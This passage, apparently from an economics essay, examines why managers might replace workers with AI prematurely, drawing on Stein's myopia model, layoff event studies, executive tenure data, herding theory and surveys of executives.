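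In the model, a company's underlying profit has a lasting part, which drifts up or down over the years, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody, not even the manager, can observe the two parts separately. Investors see only the total and use it to forecast later profits. When profit is $1 higher than they expected, they raise their forecast for every later year by a fraction α of that dollar. α is close to 1 when lasting changes are large compared with luck, and close to 0 when they are small.

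The manager can raise this year's profit by borrowing from next year's. This does not mean taking out a bank loan. It means skipping spending that would have paid off later, or selling assets too soon. Borrowing an amount b this year costs c(b) next year:

reported profit this year = underlying profit + b − c(last year's b)

The manager starts with the cheapest ways to borrow, so each extra dollar costs more than the last. Even the first dollar costs 1 + r, where r is the yearly return that shareholders require, so the company is worth most when the manager borrows nothing. Investors can't directly see b, the amount borrowed.

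Suppose the manager will sell a fraction π of their shares at today's price and keep the rest. One more borrowed dollar adds $1 to this year's profit. It also raises investors' forecasts by α a year for ever, which adds α/r to the company's value today, and the manager benefits from this on the shares they sell. Next year the dollar costs c′(b), meaning the cost of the last dollar borrowed, but the manager bears that only on the shares they kept. The manager borrows until the gain equals the cost:

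1 + πα/r = (1 − π) × c′(b) / (1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's result:

c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

With a required return of 10%, the formula gives the following limits on what a manager will give up next year for one more dollar of profit now:

| Share of stock the manager will sell (π) | Profit is a weak guide to the future (α = 0.1) | Profit is a strong guide (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
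| None | $1.10 | $1.10 |
| 10% | $1.34 | $1.83 |
| 20% | $1.65 | $2.75 |

A manager who will sell none of their shares makes the right decision for the company, but one who will sell a fifth of them may give up $2.75 next year to show an extra dollar today.

Investors know this and allow for it. Suppose a company borrows $1m every year and each loan costs it $1.47m the next year. Reported profit is then always $0.47m below underlying profit, and investors add the $0.47m back. Their estimate of underlying profit is right on average, so the borrowing doesn't raise the share price.

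A manager who stops borrowing is nevertheless worse off at first. This year's profit is still reduced by the $1.47m cost of last year's borrowing, with no new $1m to offset it. Investors add back the usual $0.47m and conclude that underlying profit is $1m lower than it is. With α at 0.5 and r at 10%, they value the company $5m lower. The price recovers later, too late for a manager who is selling now. Investors could not fix this by trusting managers not to borrow, because every manager would then have a reason to borrow. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each act in their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

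Besides a planned sale, the fraction π can represent the chance of a takeover that would force the manager to sell, pay linked to this year's share price, or a company's need to raise money by issuing shares. The payments company Klarna, for example, promoted its use of AI in place of staff before its 2025 stock-market listing. Vesting has the same effect, which fits Edmans and colleagues' finding that investment grew more slowly around vesting dates.

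Michael Jensen, the best-known defender of the opposite view, argued that pressure from investors disciplines managers who would otherwise waste money on projects they like. Stein accepts that such pressure has benefits, but doubts that it removes only the bad projects. It can be hard to tell from company accounts which view is right. After leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with borrowed money, firms tend to reduce costs and investment. Profit margins could then rise because the firm wastes less, or because it has cut spending that would have raised later profits.

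### An AI layoff as borrowed profit

Stein's model assumes that investors cannot see the value of some spending, and one of his examples closely resembles a support desk. A company that assigns more staff to its clients may earn their loyalty for years, but its accounts show only higher operating costs. Investors can more easily identify spending on a new factory, so a manager trying to impress them is less likely to cut it.

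Investors can see a layoff and estimate the wages it saves, but they can't easily see how often the AI fails, whether anyone tested it or how many customers will leave. In the support company example, replacing the agents at once adds an expected $3.8m more to first-year adjusted profit than the pilot does, but is worth $0.8m less overall. The costs that come later, or that adjusted profit leaves out, must therefore be $4.6m higher, or about $1.21 for each extra dollar of first-year adjusted profit.

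At a required return of 10%, a manager who plans to keep all their shares would refuse, because the limit is $1.10. A manager who will sell a tenth of their shares would accept if investors judge the company by adjusted profit, even if investors treat profit as a weak guide to the future.

Leaving severance out makes the problem worse. Investors reasonably exclude one-off costs from their forecasts, since a company doesn't pay the same severance every year. But they count the wage saving in full because it looks permanent, even though the company may have to hire the agents back.

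In the model, investors can learn little from current profit at a young company whose future depends on an unfinished product, so α is low. At a mature company with steady customers, α is higher, so the manager has more to gain from an early cut. If investor pressure causes premature replacement, such replacement should be more common at mature companies than at young ones whose managers own as much stock and have the same AI.

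### What managers do to meet profit forecasts

Managers say they make this kind of trade. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, mostly finance chiefs. About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance if their company were about to miss a profit target. About 55% said they would delay a new project to meet the target, even if that cost the company some value. And 78% would give up some long-run value to keep profits smooth, though most would give up only a little.

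The survey asked executives about hypothetical situations and did not ask about replacing workers with technology. Even so, a striking number admitted to something that reflects badly on them.

A company that buys back its own shares divides its profit among fewer of them, so profit per share can rise even if total profit doesn't. In *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016) calculated what each company's profit per share would have been without a buyback. They then compared companies that would have narrowly missed analysts' forecasts with companies that would have narrowly met them. A cent or so separates the two groups, so they should otherwise be much alike. The companies that would have missed were far more likely to buy back shares, and they went on to reduce employment and investment.

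This comparison is the closest evidence that pressure to meet forecasts leads companies to cut jobs. But the companies may have cut staff to pay for the buybacks rather than to raise profit directly, and the comparison does not show that the lost jobs were worth keeping. In Jensen's view, some of them would have been waste. Researchers could apply the same design to AI by checking whether companies about to narrowly miss a forecast are more likely to announce layoffs attributed to AI, and whether they later hire people to do more of that work.

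### How shares react to ordinary layoffs

Economists measure investors' reactions to layoff announcements with event studies. They estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then subtract that from the actual change in the share price around the announcement. The difference is the abnormal return. If a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market, and it falls 2% on a day when the market falls 1%, the abnormal return is −0.8%. The period has to be short, usually a few days, because over months too many other events affect the share price.

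Investors learn from a layoff that costs will fall, but they may also learn that the company is in worse shape than they thought. The abnormal return reflects both pieces of news, along with anything else the company announces that day. It leaves out whatever investors had already expected.

Farber and Hallock (2009), in *The Changing Relationship Between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices*, studied several thousand layoff announcements that large US companies made between 1970 and 1999. Share price reactions became less negative over that period. One explanation they consider is that more companies were cutting jobs to become efficient and fewer because demand had fallen. A layoff was therefore less of a warning sign by the end of the century than it had been in the 1970s, but this does not mean that layoffs reliably raised share prices.

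More recently, investors seem to have turned against layoffs that companies explain in reassuring terms. In *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, Clifford (2025) reports the bank's analysis of recent layoff announcements. Most of the increase in layoffs came from companies that gave benign reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Their shares fell by 2% on average, and those of companies that cited restructuring fell further. The companies' debt, interest costs and capital spending also grew faster that year than those of others in their industries, while their profits grew more slowly.

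Goldman's analysts suspect that investors did not believe the explanations and assumed that the companies needed to save money. If so, a weak company gains little by blaming automation for its layoffs. But the 2% fall can't show how investors would treat a healthy company with AI that works, because the companies in the analysis were already doing worse than their peers.

### How shares react to AI layoffs

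The most direct evidence on AI comes from Ma and colleagues, who examined hundreds of announcements of AI investments and AI layoffs by US public companies over five years. The average return on news of a layoff was close to zero. Some companies' shares rose, including those of the payments company Block, but in more than half of cases the return was negative or close to zero.

That is strong evidence that investors don't generally reward AI layoffs. It is weaker evidence against a reward in particular cases, since nearly half of the reactions could have been clearly positive. An average near zero can mean that investors hardly cared or that large rises and falls cancelled out, and these would give managers different incentives.

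How much managers can learn from a share-price reaction also depends on the size of the layoff. Suppose a company worth $100bn cuts 4,000 jobs that cost $100,000 each. It saves $400m a year, and if that saving lasted for ever, at a 10% return it would be worth $4bn, or 4% of the company's value, before tax and the cost of the AI. If the share price didn't react to a cut that large, it would suggest that investors had expected it, doubted the saving or saw bad news in it. The support company's $4.5m saving would add less than 0.05% to the value of a company that size. No event study could detect so small a change, so managers can learn very little from near-zero reactions to small cuts.

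Ma thinks the muted reactions reflect hidden costs, above all the effect on the employees who remain. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. They were most negative about job security, and became sharply more negative after a company announced AI layoffs. Companies whose employees felt worse about AI were also less productive. In about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors, managers were consistently optimistic about AI, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity.

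In the Miami Herald interview *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, Ma goes further and says that employees' negative feelings are hurting productivity. The published findings support a link between the two, but not necessarily that the feelings are the cause. A badly chosen AI system could both make employees unhappy and slow them down, even without layoffs. The fall in sentiment after layoffs is better evidence for Ma's claim that layoffs turn employees against AI than for the claim that their hostility then lowers output.

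If Ma is right, the break-even failure rate from the support example is too high. Suppose the company has another 1,000 employees who cost $60,000 each a year, and the layoff reduces their output by 1%. That loss of $0.6m a year lowers the break-even rate from 9 to 7.8 percentage points. A pilot that keeps the support agents in their jobs would not reveal this loss, because nobody has been laid off yet.

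### Why counting fallers says little

In a more widely quoted analysis, the broadcaster CNBC tracked 23 companies in the S&P 500 that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them, or about 56%, were trading below their announcement-day price, according to Market Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Nike's shares had fallen about 35% since January, and Salesforce's about 32% since the previous September.

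The often-repeated average fall of 25% covers only the 13 companies whose shares fell. If the other ten had risen by an average of 32.5%, the average change for all 23 would be zero. Even if layoffs had no effect on share prices and each share was as likely to fall as to rise, there would be about a one-in-three chance of 13 or more of the 23 falling.

The count also doesn't compare these companies with similar ones that did not announce AI layoffs. Salesforce's share price was measured over eight months, so it could also reflect anything else that happened to Salesforce and other software companies in that time. Market Briefs itself mentions other pressures on the companies, including tariffs, the Iran war and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring. The falls look worse because the market as a whole was reaching record highs, but a few very large companies can lift the market while many others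 decline.

Even with a good control group, eight months is too long to detect a 2% effect like the one Goldman reported. If a share's price typically moves 2% a day for company-specific reasons, it will typically move about 26% over that period. Averaging 23 companies reduces this noise only to about 5 or 6 percentage points.

The same caution applies when shares rise after layoffs. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, announced 4,000 job cuts in May 2026, and its shares rose 16% in after-hours trading. But according to DevOps Paradox's *Are Layoffs Really Because of AI?* (2026), the company had just reported record revenue of $15.8bn and a 35% rise in net income, and its finance chief told analysts that the cuts were not about savings. The share price alone doesn't show how much of the 16% rise, if any, was due to the layoffs.

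### When AI talk raises the price for a while

Real investors may be fooled, at least briefly, unlike those in Stein's model, who never are. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, studied AI washing at about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China between 2018 and mid-2025, excluding financial and information technology firms. They measured AI talk by how often companies used AI terms in their reports and presentations, and gave it more weight where an AI model classified the accompanying charts and pictures as not supporting the claims.

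Companies whose AI talk was one standard deviation stronger had abnormal returns about 1.3 percentage points higher over the seven days around their earnings announcements. Over 180 days, talk alone brought no measurable gain, while real investment in AI was associated with higher returns. Wen and Guo classed companies as AI washing if they were in the top 30% of their industry for AI talk but in the bottom half for real AI investment over the next four quarters. Among these companies, each additional standard deviation of talk was associated with a 180-day return about 7 percentage points lower. Short-term investors tended to buy into companies with more AI talk, and long-term institutions reduced their holdings in AI-washing companies.

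A manager who sold shares within days of the announcement would have gained from the talk, but one who had to hold them for most of a year would not. This is a reason to make vesting periods longer.

The early rise is more convincing than the later fall. Wen and Guo describe the gain as lasting three to six months, though their test covers only seven days. The washing label also depends on what companies invested after they made their claims, so investors could not have known at the time which companies would get it. A company whose business deteriorated afterwards might cut its AI investment and see its shares fall. Wen and Guo would then count it as punished for washing, even if its claims had been sincere.

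The study covers claims about AI, not layoffs, and investors may react differently to the two. Because a layoff is far more expensive than a claim, it might persuade investors that the company really believes in its AI, but it might also alarm them more.

### Why managers might cut early without an average reward

A near-zero average reaction rules out the simplest incentive, that any company can raise its share price by announcing an AI layoff. Managers may still have reason to cut jobs too early, but the explanations that follow are inferences, because none of these studies measured how managers expected their share price to react or how those expectations affected their decisions.

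In Stein's model, managers gain nothing by borrowing profit from future years, because investors already expect it, but a manager who stops borrowing sees the share price fall. AI layoffs could work the same way. If investors expect every large company to cut some staff, an announcement that meets their expectations will hardly move the share price, while a company that keeps its staff and reports lower margins will look badly run. An event study of layoffs would miss this penalty, because a company that decides not to cut has nothing to announce.

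Even if a company's shares fall when it keeps its staff, managers who cut jobs may still be serving their owners' interests. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School, cited by Market Briefs, points out that if every company uses AI to cut costs, competition cancels out the gain. A company's shares would then barely react to job cuts, but they would fall if it refused to make cuts and lost business to cheaper rivals. The penalty encourages premature cuts only if investors punish companies for waiting even when waiting is worth more.

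Managers may also focus more on a vivid success such as Block's than on an average they have never seen. For executives with stock options, this can even be rational. If one AI layoff in ten raised the share price by 20% and the other nine each lowered it by 2%, the average gain would be only 0.2%. But an executive with soon-to-expire options to buy at today's price would gain 20% of that price if it rose and lose nothing if it fell, for an expected gain of 2%. An executive who owns ordinary shares would expect only the 0.2%. Most large companies now pay executives more in shares than in options, so this motive probably applies to a minority of executives.

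Some managers may be wrong about investors. If they believe what Cappelli says investors want, they may cut jobs expecting a rise in the share price that doesn't come. Their mistake would be honest, but pay would still be part of the cause, because they would not have cared about the share price if they didn't own shares. Such mistakes should become rarer as more boards learn how little share prices have moved.

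Researchers could separate these explanations with data that mostly exist already. They could look for a penalty for waiting by measuring a company's abnormal returns when it tells investors that it is keeping its staff while it tests AI, or when a close rival announces a cut and the company does not. They could test the influence of vivid successes by checking whether AI layoffs become more common in the months after a share price jump like Block's, especially at companies whose executives hold many options or shares close to vesting.

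The price reaction alone can't identify which cuts are premature. Stein makes a similar point about investment. Shares tend to rise when companies announce new projects, but that doesn't show that managers invest enough, because managers who demand too high a return will announce only their best projects. With layoffs, the bias is in the opposite direction. Managers who cut too readily will announce many cuts of little or no value, which pulls the average reaction towards zero or below. Researchers would therefore need to follow each company for several years and record its service quality and rehiring.

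## Short tenures, reputation and imitation

An executive who expects to leave before the AI's failures surface counts the saving but not the cost. Economists call this the horizon problem.

Suppose the manager in the support company example gets a yearly bonus based on adjusted profit, which leaves out severance but includes the cost of rebuilding the team. Let q be the chance that the manager is still in the job, and still collecting the bonus, in the second year. The profit on which the manager can expect to earn a bonus, in millions of dollars, is then:

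replace at once: 3.6 − 1.8q

pilot, then decide: −0.2 + 2.4q

A manager who is certain to stay gets $2.2m from the pilot and $1.8m from the alternative. But the manager prefers the pilot only if q, the probability of staying, is above about 90%, so a one-in-eight chance of leaving is enough to reverse the preference. If the bonus calculation included severance, the threshold would fall to 78%.

### How long managers stay in post

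Many managers can't be sure of keeping their jobs. *Protecting Your Friends* (Hadlock, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tracked division heads at 367 listed US companies between 2000 and 2015. In an average year, 18% of them changed jobs, with about 12% leaving the company and 6% moving within it.

A support manager with the same 82% chance of staying would slightly prefer to cut at once. With a bonus of 2% of adjusted profit, the manager would gain about $7,000 more from the cut than from the pilot, compared with $76,000 for a manager who is sure to leave. Professional pride could easily outweigh $7,000. The horizon problem is therefore much more serious for managers who know they are leaving than for those who might leave.

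Half of the divisions had sales above about $880m, so the head of a single support desk may move more or less often than the managers of those divisions. Figures for lower-level managers usually don't measure time in a single job. The Oregon Employment Department's *Employee Tenure (Still) Averages Four Years* gives a median of 5.7 years for US managers in 2024, but that is time with the employer, including any earlier jobs there.

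In June 2025, chief executives of S&P 500 companies had been in post for an average of 7.6 years, compared with 3.3 years for chief operating officers, according to Spencer Stuart's *S&P 500 C-Suite Snapshot 2025*. O'Kelley and Combe report in *Global CEO Turnover Index* that chief executives who left large companies around the world in the first half of 2026 had served for an average of 9.0 years, up from 6.6 a year earlier. Only 101 left, the fewest in any first half for nine years. A record 234 left in all of 2025, according to Russell Reynolds Associates' *Shorter Runways, Higher Stakes*.

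A chief executive's yearly chance of leaving is a more useful guide to their horizon than average tenure, because one who has served for 12 years may be about to retire. Russell Reynolds Associates counted 59 S&P 500 chief executives who left in 2025, or about 12% of the total. At that rate, a chief executive has an 88% chance of lasting another year and a 53% chance of lasting five. A division head's chance of lasting five years is 37%.

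Most chief executives can therefore expect to still be in the job when a support desk's refunds and lost customers show up in the accounts, but far fewer will be there if the company runs short of experienced staff because it stopped training beginners. The horizon problem is greatest for these slow losses, which Rohde calls capability debt. Rohde cites earlier research linking short horizons to too little spending on workforce training, even without AI.

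The risk of dismissal can also push a manager to cut staff too early. Hadlock and colleagues found that division heads with no ties to the chief executive were more likely to lose their jobs when their divisions did badly. Results made no such difference for those who had shared a school, employer or organisation with the chief executive. Each year, 6.4% of these connected managers left, compared with 12.9% of the others. A connected manager could more safely run a pilot that lowers this year's profit.

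However, job security did not make the connected managers better at their jobs. When they were kept on after poor results, their divisions did not recover unusually well. Making managers harder to dismiss would lead them to plan further ahead, but it might also keep bad managers in charge.

### What executives do before they leave

The best-known evidence for the horizon problem comes from research spending. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, studied companies with large, continuing research programmes and found that chief executives spent less on research in their final years. US companies generally have to deduct research spending from profit immediately but spread the cost of a factory over many years, so cutting research raises this year's profit more than cutting the same amount from factory spending. Dechow and Sloan found no matching fall in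 investments whose cost could be spread, which suggests that executives were trying to raise profit rather than save cash.

Chief executives who owned more shares cut research less. This fits the horizon explanation, because executives whose shares they keep or receive after leaving still bear the later costs of those cuts.

Later researchers disagreed about whether final-year cuts are common. Gibbons and Murphy (1992), in *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, expected to find them but found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in a chief executive's last years. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), who used pay surveys covering 1971 to 1989, attributed falls in research spending before departures to poor company performance. A struggling company may cut its research budget and replace its chief executive, even if the chief executive had not planned to leave.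 Cazier (2011) studied retirements, which depend less on performance, and concluded that chief executives do not cut research spending before they retire.

The results may be mixed partly because boards anticipate the problem. Cheng (2004), in *R&D expenditures and CEO compensation*, tested whether boards' pay committees try to prevent such cuts. Changes in chief executives' pay followed changes in research spending more closely when the chief executive was near retirement and when the company faced a small loss or a small fall in profit. Executives are most tempted to cut research at those times. An executive near retirement who cut research could therefore expect to lose pay.

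Boards would find it harder to protect an AI pilot in this way. Companies usually report research spending separately, but they include the cost of a pilot in general expenses and don't report the cost of not running one. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* also questions the evidence on research cuts because investors can see research spending. A chief executive should therefore have little chance of cutting it unnoticed, so the cuts may have another explanation. This objection is weaker for AI layoffs, because investors rarely see the excess failure rate.

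Short tenures could also cause premature cuts just after an executive arrives, because a new chief executive can blame the cost of a restructuring on the previous one and then take credit for the savings. The horizon problem instead predicts more cuts shortly before executives leave. Both would make layoffs more common at companies that change leaders often, so a correlation between average tenure and layoffs would not show which was responsible.

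No well-known study has yet linked executives' tenure to replacing workers with AI. A good test would use chief executives with a fixed retirement age, since they reach it regardless of the company's results or the arrival of capable AI. If the horizon problem matters, those within a year or two of that age should replace workers after less testing of the AI than similar chief executives with a decade left, and their successors should have to refill the jobs more often.

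### Why failing together is safer than failing alone

Even managers who expect to stay for years may cut jobs too early if their reputation depends on how they compare with others. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed how such managers can rationally ignore their own evidence and copy someone else.

In the model, some managers are competent and others are not, and nobody can tell who is competent. Competent managers tend to reach the same conclusion because their information reflects the same facts, but unpredictable events sometimes make them all wrong together. Incompetent managers see only noise, and their mistakes are unrelated to one another.

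Suppose that half of all managers are competent, and that an AI system is equally likely to work or fail. Competent managers always agree with one another and are right 80% of the time. The others guess. Two managers at different companies decide, one after the other, whether to replace their staff. Boards and recruiters then see what each manager did and whether the AI worked, and they estimate how likely the second manager is to be competent:

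| Outcome | Chance that the second manager is competent |
|---|---|
| Both managers were right | 65% |
| Only the second was right | 53% |
| Both were wrong | 46% |
| Only the second was wrong | 13% |

If two managers make the same mistake, both may be competent and have had the same bad luck, so the mistake does little harm to their reputations. But if they disagreed, at least one must be incompetent, probably the one who was wrong.

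Now suppose the first manager has already replaced the staff, but the second manager's own evidence suggests that the AI isn't ready. Both managers' evidence is equally good, so the second manager thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI works. Copying the first manager gives the second an average reputation of 56%, compared with 33% for waiting. Boards may realise that the second manager would have copied the first regardless. They then learn nothing from the agreement, and the second manager's reputation stays at 50%. That is still better than 33%, provided boards take disagreement as a sign of what the manager really thinks.

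If the support company has only a 50% chance of the lower failure rate, replacing the agents at once loses it an expected $1.25m, while the pilot is worth $0.3m. A manager who cares only about reputation would still replace them at once if a rival had done so.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may copy each other even if competent managers' errors are unrelated. If a rival were confident that an AI works and a manager doubted it, the two judgments would cancel out, and the manager would fall back on what most people believe. If most people think the AI works, copying the rival gives the manager the best chance of looking right.

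Imitation can delay replacement as easily as hasten it. If the first manager keeps the staff, the second has the same reason to copy that choice, even with good evidence that the AI is ready. Whether managers replace workers too early or too late depends on who moves first and on what everyone expects.

Public predictions can therefore influence managers. When Block announced its layoffs in February 2026, its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion and make similar changes within a year. If boards believe such a prediction, they will see a manager who waits as unusual, while a manager whose cuts fail can expect many others to have made the same mistake. The prediction could have this effect even if Dorsey believed it and it turned out to be correct.

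### Evidence that companies copy each other

The best evidence of imitation concerns investment in AI. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, ran an experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries. They asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, then gave the true figures to a randomly chosen half. On average, firms' estimates for their domestic peers were 14 percentage points too low. Firms that received the true figures planned to devote 10.1% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.3% for the others.

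Almost all of the effect came from beliefs about firms in the same country. When a firm's estimate of the share of domestic peers investing in AI rose by one percentage point, the share of its investment it planned to spend on AI rose by 0.57 points. Beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect.

Baumann and colleagues suggest that firms may not want to fall behind close competitors, or may learn from similar firms that AI is worth having. The effect was stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that competition is part of the explanation. They did not test whether managers' concern for their reputation plays a role, but it could produce the same difference between domestic and foreign peers, because boards are likely to compare a manager with domestic rivals.

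A firm that learns something true from its peers makes a better decision about when to cut jobs. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that competition can force firms to cut even if all of them would have been better off waiting. Of these explanations, only imitation to protect a reputation requires managers to act against what they believe is best for their company. The experiment also measured plans to invest in AI, not layoffs, and a firm can invest while keeping its staff.

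An earlier experiment in Italy had less clear results. Cullen, Faia and colleagues gave about half of 3,000 firms accurate figures on how many competitors used AI and robots. According to UCLA Anderson Review, 44.3% of the informed firms planned to adopt robotics by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. The information had no significant effect on plans for AI.

In both experiments, firms underestimated how much new technology their rivals were using. Managers who follow the news could easily overestimate how many rivals have replaced workers with AI, because companies that keep their staff rarely announce it, but neither experiment covered this.

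The evidence on layoffs themselves predates the AI boom. The strategy professor Julian Kolev and a co-researcher studied Fortune 500 companies from 1970 to 2010 and found that their layoff announcements clustered more than chance would explain. In SMU Cox's *Layoff Announcements Come in Clusters* (2017), Kolev describes the pattern as cause and effect, with other companies following a large one. SMU Cox also reports that comparable private companies showed no such clustering. This suggests that public attention is part of the explanation, since a bad economy would affect private companies too.

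Public companies may be copying only the timing of each other's layoffs. They tended to announce layoffs in the days after bad economic news, when share prices fall less in response. A company that had already decided to cut 500 jobs could wait for a rival to announce first and still cut only 500. To show that imitation causes premature replacement, researchers would have to find companies that would not have cut jobs if their rivals hadn't.

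Companies in the same industry also face the same conditions, so some layoffs that look like imitation may be separate responses to the same fall in demand. The Cleveland Fed's *Competitors' Stock Price Reaction to Mass Layoff Announcements* finds that layoff announcements by S&P 500 companies mostly carry news about the whole industry. Competitors' shares tended to move in the same direction as the announcing company's. Jeffrey Pfeffer, a management scholar, gives imitation a larger role. In Stanford GSB's *Why “Copycat” Layoffs Won’t Help Tech Companies*, he calls layoffs in the technology industry "basically an instance of social contagion", though he bases this on decades of studying companies and not on a test.

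### What managers learn in business school

Managers may also act alike because they had the same training. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), Acemoglu, He and le Maire found that within five years of companies appointing managers with business degrees, wages were 6% lower in the United States and 3% lower in Denmark than they would otherwise have been. The companies did not increase output, investment or employment any faster.

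Companies might appoint such managers because they already plan to hold down wages. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked at appointments that followed a previous manager's retirement or death, and again found lower wages. They also found that when foreign demand for a company's exports rose, managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with workers, while those with business degrees did not. The business-trained managers were no better at increasing sales or profits from the new demand.

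These results suggest that training can make managers keener to reduce labour costs without making them better at running a company. Such a manager might give more weight to an AI system's wage savings than to its failure rate. But the study was about pay, not layoffs or AI. Lower wages with unchanged output also mean higher profits, so the managers may have served their shareholders well. Their behaviour would be an agency problem only if it later cost the owners more than it saved.

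### Managers who prefer a quiet life

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) found that managers under less pressure did not make better long-term decisions, which is evidence against the idea that managers are generally too eager to restructure. They studied US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. The laws applied to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories were, so they could compare factories in the same place whose owners did and did not have the protection. This reduces the risk of confusing the law's effects with those of the local economy.

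Managers who gained protection paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. They closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that these managers wanted to avoid difficult decisions rather than build empires.

Managers like these would probably replace workers with AI too late. The finding also weakens the case for curing short-termism by giving managers more security, since the protected managers did not invest more. But the finding is about factories, and a manager who avoids closing a plant might still welcome an AI product that is supposed to save money with little effort.

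Two founders whose companies are known for replacing workers with AI fit neither pattern. Jack Dorsey, who co-founded Block in 2009, and Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who co-founded Klarna in 2005, still run their companies and own large stakes in them. They can expect to be there when failures surface, and they will lose money if the cuts prove to be mistakes. Block's founders also hold shares with extra votes, so Dorsey is unusually safe from a takeover and could have chosen a quiet life instead of making cuts.

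Short tenure doesn't explain these founders' decisions, and fear of standing out seems an unlikely reason because they moved before most of their peers. They may have judged the technology correctly, or been too optimistic about it. A founder with no plans to leave may also act early to be known for seeing the future first. Klarna had a further reason to impress investors before its 2025 listing, however long Siemiatkowski intended to stay.

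Two famous founders are too few to show that founders cut earlier than hired managers. They may be famous partly because they spoke so openly about replacing workers, while a hired chief executive who did the same might have called it a reorganisation. But their influence could spread the problem to companies with different incentives, if hired managers with short horizons copy founders who can survive being wrong. Those managers may take the same risk without the founders' evidence or stake in the result.

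## Cuts based on what AI is expected to do

In an anticipatory layoff, a company cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work later, before anyone has shown that it can. Managers can replace workers too early in this way even when they gain nothing by it. They may sincerely overestimate the AI, or they may want to cut jobs for another reason and cite AI because it sounds better.

Anticipatory layoffs appear to be common. Many companies that cut staff in the name of AI were acting on its potential rather than its current performance, according to a summary by the market research company AlphaSense of an executive survey that Davenport and Srinivasan published in Harvard Business Review in January 2026. More such cuts may follow. Gizmodo's *99% of CEOs Expect AI-Driven Layoffs in the Next Two Years* reports that 99% of chief executives in a survey by the consultancy Mercer expected AI to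 lead to layoffs within two years. Only 32% of executives thought the workforce could combine human and machine abilities in the best way.

### When a forecast justifies a cut

A company can cut too early even if it correctly predicts how AI will improve. The support company lost $1.5m by dismissing its agents a year early, even though it knew that the AI's excess failure rate would fall from 12% to 5% after that year. If the better AI arrived two years late, the company would lose another $3.0m unless it paid to rebuild the team.

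The same forecast can justify leaving a vacancy open. At an excess rate of 12%, using AI for one agent's share of the work costs $15,000 a year more than employing a person. But recruiting and training a new agent costs $15,000, and dismissing that agent a year later costs $10,000 in severance. The company therefore saves $10,000 by not filling the post, although it would lose $15,000 by dismissing an existing agent.

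Many executives plan to hire less rather than dismiss people. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives expected about two-thirds of AI's effect on their workforce to come from reduced hiring, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

Cutting jobs slowly can also give a company time to learn how well the AI works. In November 2026, Procter & Gamble gave AI as one of its reasons for planning to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs before the end of the decade (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). The company can test the AI before it cuts most of the jobs, but only if its managers are free to miss the target when the tests go badly.

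### How managers overestimate AI

Demonstrations usually show typical cases. Suppose 80% of the support company's contacts are routine and 20% are exceptions, such as a refund that depends on something an agent promised last year. The AI's excess failure rate is 5% on routine contacts and 55% on exceptions, or 15% overall. A manager who sees only routine contacts would conclude that the rate is 5% and expect to gain $3.0m over two years by replacing the agents at once, but the company would lose $5.5m.

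The company's own records may not reveal the mistake. An agent who solves an odd problem by phoning a colleague in the warehouse may log it as an ordinary contact. If agents log three-quarters of the exceptions that way, the records show exceptions as only 5% of contacts, and a careful manager who used them would calculate an excess failure rate of 7.5%, below the break-even rate of 9%. But the true share of exceptions is 20%, and the AI pays for itself only if that share is less than 8%.

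Companies notice this kind of error after the staff have left. Hoque, Davenport and Scade, in *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*, write that early AI layoffs exposed gaps in what organisations knew and created new demands for human oversight. They advise companies to start by breaking jobs into tasks rather than by setting a headcount target.

Executives also have little direct contact with the work that AI would replace. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than two-thirds of executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. An executive who uses it mainly to draft emails and summarise reports may see it at its best and learn little about how it handles a disputed refund.

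Managers do take complexity into account when someone points it out. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) report an experiment they ran with managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026. They asked each manager to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity in work that beginners usually do. For a randomly chosen half, the work was standardised, such as maintaining data or answering recurring enquiries. For the others, the work, such as handling more complex enquiries, required judgement and knowledge of the context. The managers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

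The average for standardised work was 3.2, and complexity lowered it by about half a point. Managers also wanted people to check the AI's output, rating the importance of these checks at 4.3 for standardised work and slightly higher for complex work. So they were aware of the AI's limits. But Rost and Stephany told the managers which kind of work it was, which managers normally have to find out for themselves. Complex work looks standardised if its exceptions don't appear in the records.

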